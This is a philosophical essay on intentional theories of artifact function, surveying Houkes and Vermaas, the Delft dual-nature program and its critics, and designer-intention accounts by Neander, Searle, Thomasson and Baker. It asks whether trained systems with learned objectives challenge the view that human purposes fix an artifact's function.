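# Intentional theories of artifact function and artifacts with learned objectives

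## What it means for an artifact to have a function

The function of an artifact is what the artifact is for. A car is for carrying people. It also makes noise and pollutes the air on every trip, but we don't count these among its functions. In *Produced to Use*, the philosophers of technology Houkes and Vermaas (2009) draw this contrast to distinguish an artifact's function from the other things it can do. Much of the recent debate about artifact function responds to their work. The debate concerns technical artifacts, which are objects people have made to do something, such as kettles, bridges and spam filters.

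Philosophers of technology commonly hold that human purposes settle what an artifact is for, either directly, as when an inventor builds a device to open cans, or indirectly, as when manufacturers keep copying a design because buyers value one thing it does. This view is here called the derivation claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophy of Technology* describes a strong form of it, that artifact functions necessarily refer to human intentions, as central to the "dual nature" research program, which treats an artifact as both a physical object and an object of human intentions. A trained system, such as a chatbot, might threaten the derivation claim, because training can leave it pursuing an objective that none of its developers chose. If that objective is part of what the system is for, then something other than a human purpose has settled part of its function.

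### Functions, effects and passing uses

Only some of an artifact's effects are its functions. Marc Artiga (2016), in *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions*, calls a light bulb's light an essential effect and its heat an accidental one. Physics alone does not determine which effect is essential, since a heat lamp over a crate of chicks also gives off both light and heat, but its function is to heat. One mark of a function that Artiga discusses is that it explains why the artifact exists. People invented saws because they needed something to cut wood with, so cutting wood explains why saws exist and why they have teeth, while their rasping noise explains neither. This mark is a good but imperfect guide. If someone finds a stone with a hollow in it and grinds grain there, the stone seems to have acquired a function, yet grinding grain explains neither the stone's existence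 nor its shape.

Philosophers distinguish an artifact's proper function from its accidental functions. The proper function is the one by which people judge whether the artifact works or fails, and the artifact keeps it when it breaks. An accidental function is a passing use that sets no such standard, though it serves a purpose, unlike a side effect such as the noise a car makes. Driving screws is a screwdriver's proper function, and levering the lid off a paint tin is an accidental one, so nobody would call the screwdriver defective if the blade slipped off the lid.

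How often people use an artifact in a certain way does not settle whether that use is proper. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, point out that people use chairs for sitting, for resting their legs and for standing on, and cars for transport, for relaxation and occasionally for ramming a storefront in a robbery. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is common and draws mild disapproval at most, while ramming a storefront is a crime. Manufacturers make a similar distinction in warranties that improper use voids. What counts as proper use can also change over time. Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, later engineers adapted it for general communication, and some parents have since used it to listen in on a sleeping child. An artifact can also have more than one standard use. In their 2009 paper, Houkes and Vermaas mention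 aspirin, which people take occasionally in a high dose against pain and daily in a low dose against blood clots.

The word "accidental" causes some confusion in this literature. Larry Wright's 1973 paper, one of the earliest sources of the distinction, contrasts an item's function with whatever it does merely by accident. That would include both a light bulb giving off heat and a screwdriver opening a tin. On Houkes and Vermaas's narrower usage, the heat is a mere effect, and only opening the tin is an accidental function.

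### Function as a standard

A kettle with a burnt-out heating element cannot boil water, but that is still its function, which is why its owner calls it broken. Functions are in this sense normative: they set a standard that the object can meet or miss. Lynne Rudder Baker, in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009), describes an artifact's failure to carry out its intended function as a kind of error. The standard is not a moral one, since a burglar's crowbar that snaps has still failed as a crowbar. Things without functions cannot fail in this way. Artiga gives the example of a whirlpool, which has nothing it is supposed to do.

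Having a function differs from having a capacity. Longy (2006), in *Function and Probability*, gives the example of a broken coffee machine, which keeps its function after losing its capacity. Röhl and Jansen (2014), in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, define malfunction as having a function but lacking the matching disposition. The function also does not depend on how many items fail. Longy recalls Karen Neander's thought experiment in which a pandemic blinds 75% of the population, and eyes would still be for seeing. Similarly, when car makers recall a model because most of the cars have the same brake defect, nobody concludes that the brakes were for something else.

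So nobody can read an object's function off its behavior. Something else must set the standard, and human intention is the obvious candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that one can define malfunction only as a mismatch between actual and intended behavior. If they are right, the derivation claim follows almost at once, at least for any artifact that can break. On the rival account that Longy describes, however, an item's history sets the standard. Today's hearts are for pumping blood because natural selection favored earlier hearts that pumped it, and a diseased heart shares that history, so it has the same function. Malfunction therefore shows that functions depend on something beyond present performance, but not that they depend on intentions.

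### Four tests for a theory of function

In their 2003 paper *Ascribing Functions to Technical Artefacts*, Vermaas and Houkes turned these everyday facts into four tests for any theory of artifact function. They restate the tests in *Technical Functions*, where they compare their method to an engineer's, in that both first list intuitions and then translate them into specifications. They concede that the choice of tests is to some extent arbitrary, but say that anyone who dislikes it should draw up a different list and build a theory that satisfies it.

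The first test of a theory of artifact function is that it should allow artifacts "a limited number of enduring proper functions as well as more transient accidental functions". For example, it should treat seating people as a chair's proper function, and supporting someone who stands on it to change a light bulb as an accidental function.

A theory should also "introduce a concept of a proper function that allows malfunctioning", so that a broken kettle still has the function of boiling water, even though it can't perform it. This rules out any theory on which an artifact's proper function is whatever it can currently do.

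Under the third test, something beyond people's wishes must support the function they ascribe to an artifact, even if the artifact is broken or the use is temporary. Artiga's examples are that nobody can make digging holes the function of a tea bag, or flying the function of a coffee machine. The screwdriver passes the test as a tin opener because it has a stiff, flat blade. The broken kettle also passes, presumably because an intact kettle of the same build would boil water.

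The last test, innovation, is that a theory "should be able to ascribe intuitively correct functions to innovative artefacts". When Otto Gideon Sundback made his first zipper, there were no earlier zippers to copy, yet it was already for fastening two edges of cloth. Artiga gives this example in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* and adds that Sundback could sensibly have thought that an early prototype was for binding edges but did not work yet. The 2003 wording, as Artiga reports it, was more demanding. It required a theory to accept *proper* functions for "innovative or atypical artifacts", which would give even a one-off device a standard to meet from the start.

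It is unclear whether one theory can pass all four tests. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to Vermaas and Houkes, the philosopher Beth Preston argues that the first and fourth tests may be inconsistent. If the first zipper gets its function from its inventor's intention, the fourth test is easy to pass. But someone who opens a tin with a screwdriver also has an intention, and the theory must still explain why one intention creates a proper function and the other only a passing use. If function comes instead from a history of copying, the screwdriver's proper function is easy to explain, since people have kept making screwdrivers to drive screws. The first zipper, however, has no such history. Preston recommends giving up the fourth test to preserve the social side of artifact function. Vermaas and Houkes think they can keep all four with their ICE theory, which combines the designer's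 intentions, the artifact's causal role and a history of communication between designers and users.

The third test has drawn a different objection. Artiga doubts that anyone could say what physical properties would support an amulet's function of bringing luck. He thinks the same of animal sacrifices meant to please the gods, and he finds it hard to say how the ink and paper of the *Communist Manifesto* support the book's function. Preston calls functions that no item of the kind has ever been able to perform "phantom functions", and in his later paper Artiga requires any good theory to allow for them. One of his cases is the bug zapper, which people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes, though some evidence suggests that it does this badly and may even increase the number nearby. Perpetual motion machines prompt the opposite intuition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does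 not count them as a kind of artifact despite the countless attempts to build one. The amulet does show that the test is too strict to apply to all artifacts, but it remains reasonable for a kettle or a spam filter, where one can usually say what the object would need to be like to do its job.

### What counts as an artifact

To apply any of the four tests, one must first be able to identify artifacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object that someone has intentionally made, by modifying some material, to accomplish a purpose. The shavings on a woodcarver's floor are not artifacts, because the carver did not intend to produce them. Nor is a stick that someone throws for a dog, because nobody has modified it. A person who tears up a sheet of paper for no particular reason makes the scraps intentionally, but they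 are not artifacts because they have no purpose.

Each of these conditions has borderline cases. Suppose people wear a path by walking often from the kitchen to the vegetable garden. They didn't mean to make a path, so it is not an artifact, although an identical path made on purpose would be. It is hard to say whether the first path would become an artifact once its owner noticed and approved of it, or only once the owner began sweeping off the leaves. Modification also comes in degrees. Someone may use a shell from the beach as a paperweight unaltered, or wash or polish it first. A stone used as a hammer loses fragments with the first blow and soon wears into a sphere, but no particular blow turns it into a modified object.

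The philosopher Risto Hilpinen deals with such cases by adding categories. He classes sawdust as "residue", a modified but unintended by-product of making something else, and the unmodified shell as a "naturefact". The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that no useful definition of "artifact" is possible, citing cases such as seedless grapes, which owe their seedlessness to growers and still spread because people like to eat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the milder view that a classification can be partly a matter of convenience and still be a good one, if people can say what they need it for. Archaeologists, for instance, have good reason to study a discarded flint chip as closely as the scraper it came from. The distinction is worth keeping for a theory of function because the derivation claim is about things people make, not hearts or whirlpools.

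People make trained systems, but indirectly. The developers choose data, an architecture (the fixed pattern of calculations that leads from an input to an output) and a number to optimize, such as the rate of correct predictions. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal values, possibly billions of them, in small steps to improve that number. Nobody picks the values one by one or needs to know in advance what procedure they will produce.

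A trained system as a whole fits the standard definition of an artifact, since people make it deliberately and for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists software among the candidate artifacts. The system's internal values are a harder case. They resemble the path worn by people walking to the vegetable garden, because repetition shaped them and nobody designed them. The developers did want a working system, though, while the walkers only wanted vegetables.

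## The dual nature of technical artifacts

An engineer could measure every part of a kettle, or print out every internal value of a spam filter, without recording what the thing is for. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology started the dual nature program around 2000 to explain how such a description relates to an object's function. *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (Kroes and Meijers, 2002), by the program's founders, begins with two ways in which people describe the world. One describes it as physical objects that affect each other through causes, and the other as agents, mostly human beings, who represent the world and act in it on purpose.

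In the philosophy of mind, physical and intentional descriptions compete. If events in the brain fully explain why someone raised her arm, her decision to raise it seems to have nothing left to explain. Kroes and Meijers think artifacts present a different problem, because engineers need both descriptions. A physical description of a screwdriver can include its shape, mass and hardness, but never what it is for. A purely intentional description leaves out the physical structure that a function needs. For example, a pencil does not become a laptop because someone wants to compute with it. A technical artifact therefore has a "dual nature", and the program's stated aim was "to develop a coherent conceptualization of technical artifacts" that covers both sides.

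Kroes and Meijers argue that function belongs to the intentional description because artifacts can perform their functions well or badly, and they say such judgments make sense only in a world of agents. This is disputable, since on the historical account of function, natural selection sets the standard that a diseased heart fails to meet, without any agent. Kroes and Meijers planned to examine the issue by comparing artifact functions with biological ones and studying where the normativity of artifacts comes from.

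Kroes and Meijers also distinguish technical artifacts from social artifacts, such as codes of law and universities, which are human creations but not physical objects in the way a car is. They put computer programs in a separate category that seems to share some features with technical artifacts and others with social ones, but they do not list the features. One plausible reading is that a program resembles a statute in that the same text can exist on paper or on a disk, and resembles a car engine in that it works through physical causes once a machine runs it.

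### Why neither description yields the other

In an earlier paper, *Technological Explanations* (1998), Kroes, one of the program's founders, describes the problem it inherited. He observes that a functional description treats an object as a black box. For example, it describes a television set as something that produces moving pictures, without mentioning tubes or circuits. Engineers can meet that description with very different designs, so one cannot deduce a structure from a function.

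Some designers have hoped that function would determine form, under the slogan "form follows function". The design theorist David Pye objected that no design could follow from its requirements, because they usually conflict. Kroes points out that this is poor logic, since every statement follows from a contradiction. His own objection is that even consistent requirements can be met by several designs. In practice, engineers often revise the requirements as they work, so function and form develop together.

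An artifact's function also cannot be deduced from its structure, because one structure can serve several functions. Someone who had never seen a pencil might find out that it can make marks, but could not deduce from the wood and the lead that it is for writing. Archaeologists who dig up a shaped stone often work out what it was for, but they do so by asking which function would best explain its shape, and this inference can be wrong.

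In computing, a "function" is often just a rule that pairs each input with an output, so getting from structure to function may seem easier there. The philosopher David Baird proposed using this thin, mathematical notion for material devices too. Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *Reply to Critics*, answer that any physical system reliably pairs inputs with outputs, at least on average, in countless ways. The thin notion does not identify which of these pairings matter. It also rules out malfunction, because whatever the device puts out becomes part of its function. Kroes and Meijers consider a full table of a device's inputs and outputs one more structural description. By that reasoning, a complete record of how a spam filter responds to every possible message would not settle what the filter is for.

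Still, engineers routinely design structures that perform a wanted function. A design process starts with the black box and ends with a blueprint that specifies every part. According to Kroes, the finished design also contains, at least implicitly, an explanation of how the structure will perform the function. He calls this a technological explanation, and he asks how it can connect the descriptions of structure and function when neither implies the other.

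### The Newcomen engine

Kroes examines the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that pumped water out of mines from about 1712. A boiler turns water into steam, which takes up much more space. When someone opens a valve, the steam enters a cylinder, and its pressure, together with the weight of the water in the pump pipes, moves a piston to the top. The valve then closes, and cold water sprayed into the cylinder condenses the steam. This leaves a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere presses the piston down. The piston pulls on a large beam, which lifts the pump rods, and the next stroke begins. Engineers understood this early on. Mårten Triewald explained it well in 1734, although he believed that steam was only moist air.

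The explanation of the engine's motion draws on facts about steam and air pressure, on the engine's design, and on actions such as opening the valve. Together these imply that the beam will go up and down. But De Ridder (2006) reports in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* that Kroes concluded they do not imply that the engine is *for* driving pumps. They show only that people can use it to drive pumps. If the piston jams, a correct physical description of the engine predicts that the beam will stay still, but nothing in that description marks the stillness as a failure.

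Capacities don't provide a standard for what an artifact should do either. *Technical Functions as Dispositions* argues that physical dispositions, unlike functions, don't support statements about what ought to happen. For example, if a fragile glass survives a fall, we don't say that it should have broken.

Kroes tried to close the gap with rules of action. If the engine will drive a pump when operated properly, then a person who wants to drive a pump can follow the rule "To drive a water pump, use a Newcomen steam engine". The engine is then a means to an end, and so it acquires a function. De Ridder replies that such rules are too easy to find. A guitarist who wants to play a solo has good reason to use an electric guitar, and one who wants to smash a loudspeaker may have equally good reason to swing it. Both rules rest on true causal claims, and we cannot tell from the guitar or the rules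 that it is for playing music and not for smashing loudspeakers.

De Ridder thinks Kroes tried to explain both how an artifact works and what it is for, using only what the first explanation needs. Facts about the artifact itself, such as its parts, their arrangement and their behavior, are enough to explain how it works, but explaining what it is for requires facts about its surroundings or its past. Biologists already separate these tasks. Dissection shows how a heart pumps blood, while theories that appeal to natural selection or to the heart's present contribution to survival are meant to explain why pumping is its function. The theory of technological explanation can then "pass the buck", in de Ridder's phrase, and leave the normative question to a theory of function.

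The two tasks are still related. An explanation of how an object could do something is good evidence for claiming that this is its function. A designer who means to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks has no such evidence, so de Ridder denies that the result is a spacecraft. A mechanic looking for a fault also needs to know how the parts were supposed to interact.

De Ridder then has to explain where the "supposed to" comes from. He imagines a car that has taken its owner to work every day for a year and one morning fails to start. The owner has also regularly driven a child around until the child fell asleep. If the child stays awake one evening, the owner might say that the car ought to have worked, but this complaint is weaker, even though past experience supports it just as well. The difference is that competent engineers designed the car for transport and told buyers so, and buyers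 have a right to rely on that. De Ridder allows that a new use can also become standard once enough people adopt it. His reply to Kroes separates two questions but doesn't weaken the derivation claim, because his answer to the second still derives the standard from the beliefs, intentions and actions of designers and users.

### Kroes's hybrid view

Kroes (2012) returned to the subject in the book *Technical Artefacts*, which describes technical artifacts as hybrid objects that combine physical and intentional features. He uses this account to develop a theory of functions, a theory of artifact kinds and an analysis of engineering design. He also argues that their dual nature gives artifacts a moral significance of their own, contrary to the popular idea that a tool is neutral until somebody uses it.

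Kroes (2010) had explained what makes a function hybrid in *Theories of Technical Functions*, two years before the book. He first separates being *for* something from being a thing of a certain kind. When someone uses a coin to drive a screw, the coin is then for driving screws, but it is not a screwdriver. He next takes up an ambiguity that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had noticed in talk of "ascribing" functions. A violinist who tells a friend that the object in her case is a shoulder rest says something true or false. If she instead decides to use a cushion as a shoulder rest, she gives the cushion a new function, or at least tries to. Kroes calls this second act a function *assignment*.

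The distinction between ascribing and assigning functions matters because people often say that artifacts have functions only because someone ascribes functions to them. If ascribing a function means stating that the object has it, the statement cannot make itself true. Only assignments could make functions depend on minds. One can also ask when a person is justified in believing that an object has a certain function without deciding whether minds created that function. Kroes calls theories that answer this question epistemic, and theories of what it is for the object to have the function ontological.

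Kroes places his own view between two ontological theories. One, modeled on the work of Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as its causal contribution to a capacity of the larger system, regardless of anyone's intentions. The other, modeled on the work of Peter McLaughlin, holds that an agent's beliefs and desires confer the function, whatever the object's physical capacities. Kroes holds that a technical function depends on both someone assigning it and the object's physical properties. A coin used as a screwdriver has that function because someone put it to that use and because it is thin enough to fit the slot and hard enough to turn the screw.

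### Objections about scope

Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, welcomed the program but questioned nearly every term in its name. The phrase "dual nature" once referred to the union of God and man in Christ, and the structure and function of an artifact reminded Mitcham of Descartes's body and mind. He asked whether the program would inherit the objections to Descartes. He also asked why artifacts should have only two natures, when they have chemical, structural, dynamic and many other characteristics, and whether tools, machines, artworks and poems all have the same dual character. He suspected that designing and using a computer differs from designing and using a tool.

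Kroes and Meijers replied that they did not need to settle whether mental properties reduce to physical ones. Even if functions are ultimately physical, engineers would still work with both physical and functional descriptions and would need to know how they fit together. They addressed the number of natures by sorting all of an artifact's properties into intentional ones, such as its function and cultural meaning, and non-intentional ones, such as its chemistry. They left out poems and artworks because they wanted to understand what engineers make. Their only comment on computers was that it might prove necessary to distinguish types of engineered artifact. This leaves Mitcham's doubt unresolved for computers, the case that matters most for trained systems, as does the founding text's remark that programs are partly like social artifacts.

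Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, accepts that artifacts have two natures but criticizes the Delft philosophers for equating the intentional one with function. Kroes (2006), for example, had written that a complete description of an artifact covers its functional and structural features. Vaesen's counterexamples are features that designers intended for reasons other than function. In 1986 the British company W&T Avery brought out a successor to its 1983 shop scale that did the same job with about half as many main components. The new scale was easier to assemble, which benefited the manufacturer. Windows 95 went on sale with more than 13,000 defects, by an estimate that Vaesen cites, because Microsoft preferred an early release to a perfect one.

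Vaesen also shows that an artifact can perform its function and still be a bad artifact. In the 1920s, the Tricho System used X-rays to remove clients' unwanted facial hair. The treatment worked, but it also caused skin cancer, and American regulators banned the device in the 1940s. Vaesen rejects the reply that its real function was *safe* hair removal, because if safety belongs to the function, so do endless other conditions, such as not electrocuting the user and not making as much noise as an airplane.

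The Delft philosophers conceded much of this. In *Dual-nature and collectivist frameworks for technical artefacts*, Houkes, Kroes and colleagues (2011) distinguish a stronger and a weaker reading of their framework, defend only the weaker one, and say that Vaesen's points supplement the framework on that reading. The derivation claim still holds after this concession, because it does not require every purpose behind an artifact to give it a function. For example, Microsoft wanted to beat its competitors, but that did not make beating them the function of Windows.

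### Collective practice and the artifact itself

Schyfter (2009), in *The bootstrapped artefact*, objects that the dual nature program uses function to explain everything else about artifacts when function itself needs explaining. His alternative, often called collectivist, comes from the sociology of knowledge. A cat would go on existing if people stopped calling it a cat, but a group's leader is leader only as long as the group treats her as one. A waiter's corkscrew falls between these cases, since the piece of metal exists whatever anyone thinks of it but is a corkscrew only because a community refers to it and uses it as one. In Schyfter's view its function is wholly social, like leadership, and continued use sustains it. A society without wine bottles might use the same object as a drill.

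Schyfter explains standards in the same way. A corkscrew that tears the cork to pieces still opens the bottle, but it is a bad corkscrew because people who drink wine don't want bits of cork in it. They also expect waiters to show the label first and open the bottle quickly, and they correct waiters who don't.

Houkes and colleagues answered that the two frameworks cover typical cases of use about equally well, in different vocabularies. The frameworks differ on unusual artifacts, including one-of-a-kind devices and types that are defective as a whole, and Houkes and colleagues find the dual nature analysis more attractive for these. The first zipper had an inventor with a purpose, but no community of users whose practice could give it a function. If every pump of a new model has the same fatal flaw, nobody has ever used one successfully. Schyfter could reply that people already know what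 to expect of a pump and so hold the new model to that standard, but this reply does not help with the zipper.

Pearce (2016), in *Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds*, tries to combine the two positions. Modern products rarely have a single author, so he attributes the intention behind them to designers and makers acting as a group. Once a product is in circulation, its users join that group and help determine what kind of thing it is. Schyfter and Delft agree that an artifact could not have a function without people. They disagree largely about whether individuals or communities give artifacts their functions.

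A more basic complaint is that the program is not about artifacts at all. Vaccari (2013), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, argues that its main theory of function, the ICE theory, sets out when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an object, and so concerns the person's beliefs. The object's material side matters only because it limits what she can reasonably believe. Vaccari finds the program unclear from early on about whether it concerns artifacts or how people think about them. The founding text presents the two natures as two ways of conceiving of artifacts, but Kroes and Meijers, in their reply to critics, call them the artifact's fundamental character.

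Vaccari thinks this focus on belief hides how technology escapes human intentions. For example, text messaging began as a side feature of mobile phones, and the QWERTY keyboard remains standard although, he says, a more effective layout exists. Designers also get ideas from the materials they work with, so the causal chain does not always run from plan to object. He still rates the program highly as an account of what people know and believe about artifacts.

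Vaccari's criticism fits the ICE theory as first stated, but it is weaker against later versions. In 2009 Vermaas reworded the theory so that the object must have the relevant capacity, whether or not anyone believes it does. Vaccari answers that designers can select an object only because they *believe* it has that capacity. That is true of selection, but the capacity is a separate condition on the object. Vermaas does grant that functions would not exist without minds, which Vaccari considers too little for a theory of what artifacts are. But a banknote's value also depends on minds, and there are still facts about what it is worth.

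### What the thesis commits one to

If a description of a kettle is incomplete without human purposes, then human intentionality is part of what a kettle is. An exact duplicate that formed by chance would boil water, but boiling water would not be its function until somebody used it that way. Kroes and Meijers draw a similar distinction in chemistry, where a catalyst that chemists designed has malfunctioned if it breaks down too quickly, but a natural compound has not malfunctioned if it fails to react as expected in an experiment.

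Kroes explains that many philosophers accept this dependence on minds because they don't want to say that a television has ends of its own. They can instead explain what it is for by appeal to human ends, which are not puzzling. This reason is weaker for a trained system that appears to pursue an objective none of its developers chose. Such a system might have something like an end of its own, although it would take a further argument to show that this end is also what the system is for.

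The thesis leaves open whose intentions give an artifact its function, and what those intentions must be like. The engineer who designed a coffee machine, the company that sells it and the office workers who use it as a plant stand may all have different human purposes for it.

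## Functions fixed by the designer's intention

The simplest version of the derivation claim is that an artifact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. A kettle is for boiling water because somebody designed it to boil water, regardless of its parts or the rest of its history. Several philosophers add conditions to this idea, though Karen Neander's 1991 account adds very few.

Neander contrasts designers with natural selection. Wings acquired the function of keeping birds in the air over many generations, as birds whose wings did this well reproduced and passed them on. A designer can foresee an effect and choose an object for it, so the object has its function at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that it is enough "if the designer believes or hopes that the artifact will have the desired effect" and picks it for that reason.

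On intentional theories, an invention can have a function even if it never works, because the designer's hope that it will work is enough. Suppose the first can opener ever made only dents cans. It has no predecessors from which to inherit a function, but it is still for opening cans, which is why its inventor regards it as a failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the designer's intention seems to be the only thing that could give such a device a function. Even Ruth Millikan, whose theory otherwise relies on copying, appeals to intention for new devices.

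Neander's account also explains why a kettle with a burnt-out element is still for boiling water. Later damage can't change what the designer intended. The account also covers devices that could never have worked. Juvshik, in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, discusses the beaked masks that people in the seventeenth century stuffed with herbs and wore against the plague. Stopping the plague was the masks' function, even though they failed to do it.

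### Functions as something people assign

John Searle gives human minds an even larger role. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, asks how money, marriages and law courts can exist in a world that consists entirely of particles in fields of force. Part of his answer is that nothing has a function until conscious beings assign it one. People do this so habitually that it takes effort to see a full bathtub as an iron hollow with water in it.

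*Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes 2003) sets out Searle's categories and then tests them. Agentive functions, such as a screwdriver's, come from how people use things. The heart's function is nonagentive, because it belongs to a theory about hearts and not to anyone's practical use of them. Searle thinks it still depends on observers, because people call pumping blood the heart's function only if they already value survival. Status functions are agentive functions that an object can perform only as long as people collectively accept that it has them. A ten-dollar bill buys lunch because Americans accept such bills as money, and almost any other object could take its place. A screwdriver turns screws because it is stiff and fits the slot, regardless of what people accept.

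Searle holds that nothing is a screwdriver unless somebody has made it, used it or thought of it as one. His view therefore lets users as well as designers assign functions.

### What the maker must know and achieve

Amie Thomasson asks a slightly different question, which is what makes an object a cup or a chair. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, answers with a condition that she takes to hold necessarily, for every object and every kind of artifact. If K stands for the kind, an object is a K only if:

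- it is the product of somebody's intention to make a K, and that intention largely succeeded;
- the maker had a substantive concept of what Ks are, which largely matched the concept that some group of earlier makers of Ks had, if there were any; and
- the maker meant to realize that concept by giving the object the features that matter for being a K.

To explain "largely succeeded", Thomasson imagines someone who wants to make a cup on a potter's wheel. If the wet clay flies off the wheel, there is no cup. If a rough hollow cylinder comes off the wheel with a gap in its base, the potter may have made a cup, although a bad one that can't hold liquid. Whether the potter has made a cup depends on how many of the intended features the potter's work gave the clay.

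The requirement of a matching concept excludes people who don't know what they are making. Thomasson borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which a madman makes a tiny pile of dirt and announces that it is a chair. He may be satisfied with it, but his idea of a chair has too little in common with that of people who make chairs. The inventor of a new kind of thing has no earlier makers to match, but she still needs some idea of what would count as success, because without one, Thomasson thinks, she is just "messing around".

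The match only needs to be rough, because concepts change over time. Keys were once cut pieces of metal, and now some are plastic cards. Thomasson offers a stronger version for kinds with strict recipes, such as Peking duck. In this version, the makers' concepts must match, and any object that meets the condition is a member of the kind.

Thomasson denies that a shared function defines a kind of artifact, since someone can build a chair purely for show. Her condition still bears on function, because many kinds have a standard one. Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, compares her view with that of Simon Evnine, who also traces what an artifact is to its maker's intentions. On Evnine's view, the maker's intention determines the artifact's kind, and the kind determines its function, so the show chair is for sitting on. This departs from the simplest version of the derivation claim, since the maker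 never wanted anyone to sit on the chair.

Lynne Rudder Baker holds that a technical artifact has its proper function essentially, and that this function is the one its designers or producers intended. She also requires some competence of these makers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baker thinks that a stop sign exists only if its maker understands what stop signs are for, knows how to make one, intends to make one for that purpose and is reasonably successful. If a cosmic ray turned a piece of scrap metal red with white lettering, the result would not be a stop sign.

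Koslicki explains that, for Baker, an artifact malfunctions only if its function is physically possible and a competent person is operating it in the intended conditions. A car that has run out of gas is therefore not malfunctioning. An amulet that fails to keep away evil spirits is not malfunctioning either, although keeping them away is its intended function.

### The matchstick spacecraft

Baker and Thomasson need their success conditions because a designer can easily intend an artifact to do something it cannot do. De Ridder gives the example of a mad designer who intends to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks. If the designer sincerely hopes that it will reach orbit, and chose the matchsticks for that purpose, then on Neander's account its function is to travel in space. De Ridder considers this absurd and blames any theory that equates an artifact's function with what its designer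 intended.

A defender of Neander could accept the conclusion that the matchsticks are for space travel, just as the beaked masks were for stopping the plague, though neither could work. But then anyone could give any object any function just by wanting it to have that function, and knowing what an object is for would give nobody a reason to expect anything of it. This defense fails the test that something beyond people's wishes must support a function.

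Thomasson and Baker can say that there is no spacecraft, because the designer achieved almost nothing of what he intended. Koslicki doubts that theories like theirs can justify this answer. She notes that on these theories a broken artifact remains a member of its kind, and that most of them also allow someone to make an artifact without altering the material, for example by deciding to use a piece of driftwood as a bench. Suppose someone decides to turn a pen into a thermometer. She hasn't altered the pen, but the driftwood wasn't altered either, and a broken thermometer can't measure temperature any more than the pen can. Koslicki sees nothing in these theories that prevents the pen from being a thermometer that doesn't work.

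One could reply that success should depend on the object's features, regardless of how it got them. The driftwood has the shape of a bench, and a broken thermometer has most of the parts of a working one, while nothing about the pen is suited to showing the temperature. This handles the pen and the matchsticks, but it is less useful for inventions, where no earlier makers have set a standard. The can opener that only dents cans has a handle and a blade in the right places. Its inventor largely succeeded if she was trying to build that mechanism, and largely failed if she was trying to build something that opens cans. Thomasson accepts that words like "cup" have vague boundaries, and this matters little for cups. But failed prototypes are the case that intention theories ought to handle best, and on Baker's account the same vagueness could make it unclear whether the failed can opener is an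 artifact with a function at all.

The success condition may also wrongly explain why the matchsticks lack a function. The masks couldn't stop the plague, just as the matchsticks can't reach orbit, yet the masks seem to have had a function and the matchsticks don't. One difference is that many people at the time had some reason, however poor, to trust the masks, while the mad designer has no reason to trust the matchsticks. Simple intention theories don't require such reasons, but the ICE theory of Houkes and Vermaas, which de Ridder prefers, does.

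### When users want something else

Neander's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, also applies to a woman who pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe. She believes that the heel can deliver a hard blow and chooses it for that effect, so on this account she gives it the function of pounding nails. But this gives her use of the heel the same standing as a hammer's function, and nobody would call the shoe a defective hammer if the heel snapped off. Preston raised the same problem about the screwdriver and the tin.

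Kroes finds the same gap in Searle's theory. Searle writes that an object is really a screwdriver because its physical features enable it to work as one. A coin's features also enable it to turn screws, yet Searle concedes in a footnote that coins are not screwdrivers. Adding that a coin works only in certain settings doesn't help, because the same is true of a carpenter's screwdriver, which is useless for repairing a tiny mechanism. The natural response is that somebody designed the screwdriver for turning screws and the coin for making payments. Kroes asks why the designers' intentions should count for more than those of users or producers.

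Perhaps they sometimes don't. Koslicki supposes, for the sake of argument, that Alexander Graham Bell first intended the telephone as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. If the inventor's intention determines what telephones are, a modern telephone would then be a hearing aid, which people happen to use for long-distance calls. She considers three ways to avoid this conclusion:

- Bell's intention might have been broader, for example to turn sound into electronic signals. But in the case as she describes it, Bell wanted to help people hear.
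- Later users might have added a second function to the first. Hearing aids would then be telephones, and would match Bell's intention better than telephones do.
- Users might sometimes have the authority to decide. This gives up the pure designer theory, and it offers no rule for cases where designers and users disagree. Nor could users settle every case, since they can't give a function to an invention that nobody has used yet.

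Koslicki concludes that makers' intentions are less powerful than these theories assume. The third option still seems the most promising, and climbing provides an example. Manufacturers first made the figure-eight, a metal device, for sliding safely down a rope. Climbers then began using it to protect a partner by controlling the partner's rope. Some think this is too dangerous, because the device can press against and break the lock on the metal clip that holds it. But most climbers use it this way, and some manufacturers now market it for both purposes. Juvshik reports the philosopher Marcel Scheele's view that the figure-eight has now acquired the second function.

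The climbers' intentions were probably no stronger or clearer than those of the woman with the shoe. But many climbers shared the new use, learned it from each other and argued about whether it was proper, and manufacturers then recommended it to strangers. Houkes and Vermaas try to explain why this matters with their idea of a use plan, which people can communicate and justify to each other.

### Products with many makers

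Accounts of the maker's intention often seem to describe a single craftsperson making a single chair. Juvshik calls this the artisan model, a term from Houkes and Vermaas, and argues that it fits few of the things people now make. One example, from Pearce's work on Honda, is the company's meetings where people from different parts of the business discuss a design problem as equals. A meeting ends with decisions and a list of assignments, but the participants may still have different ideas of what they are making. An engineer might then make a part that lacks the features she considered essential, and her colleagues might accept it because it has the features they wanted.

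Thomasson partly anticipates this problem. She uses "makers" to mean the people responsible for production, who may include the designers of factory machinery and even customers who order a product to a detailed specification. This definition covers industrial products, but it doesn't settle whose concept counts when the makers disagree.

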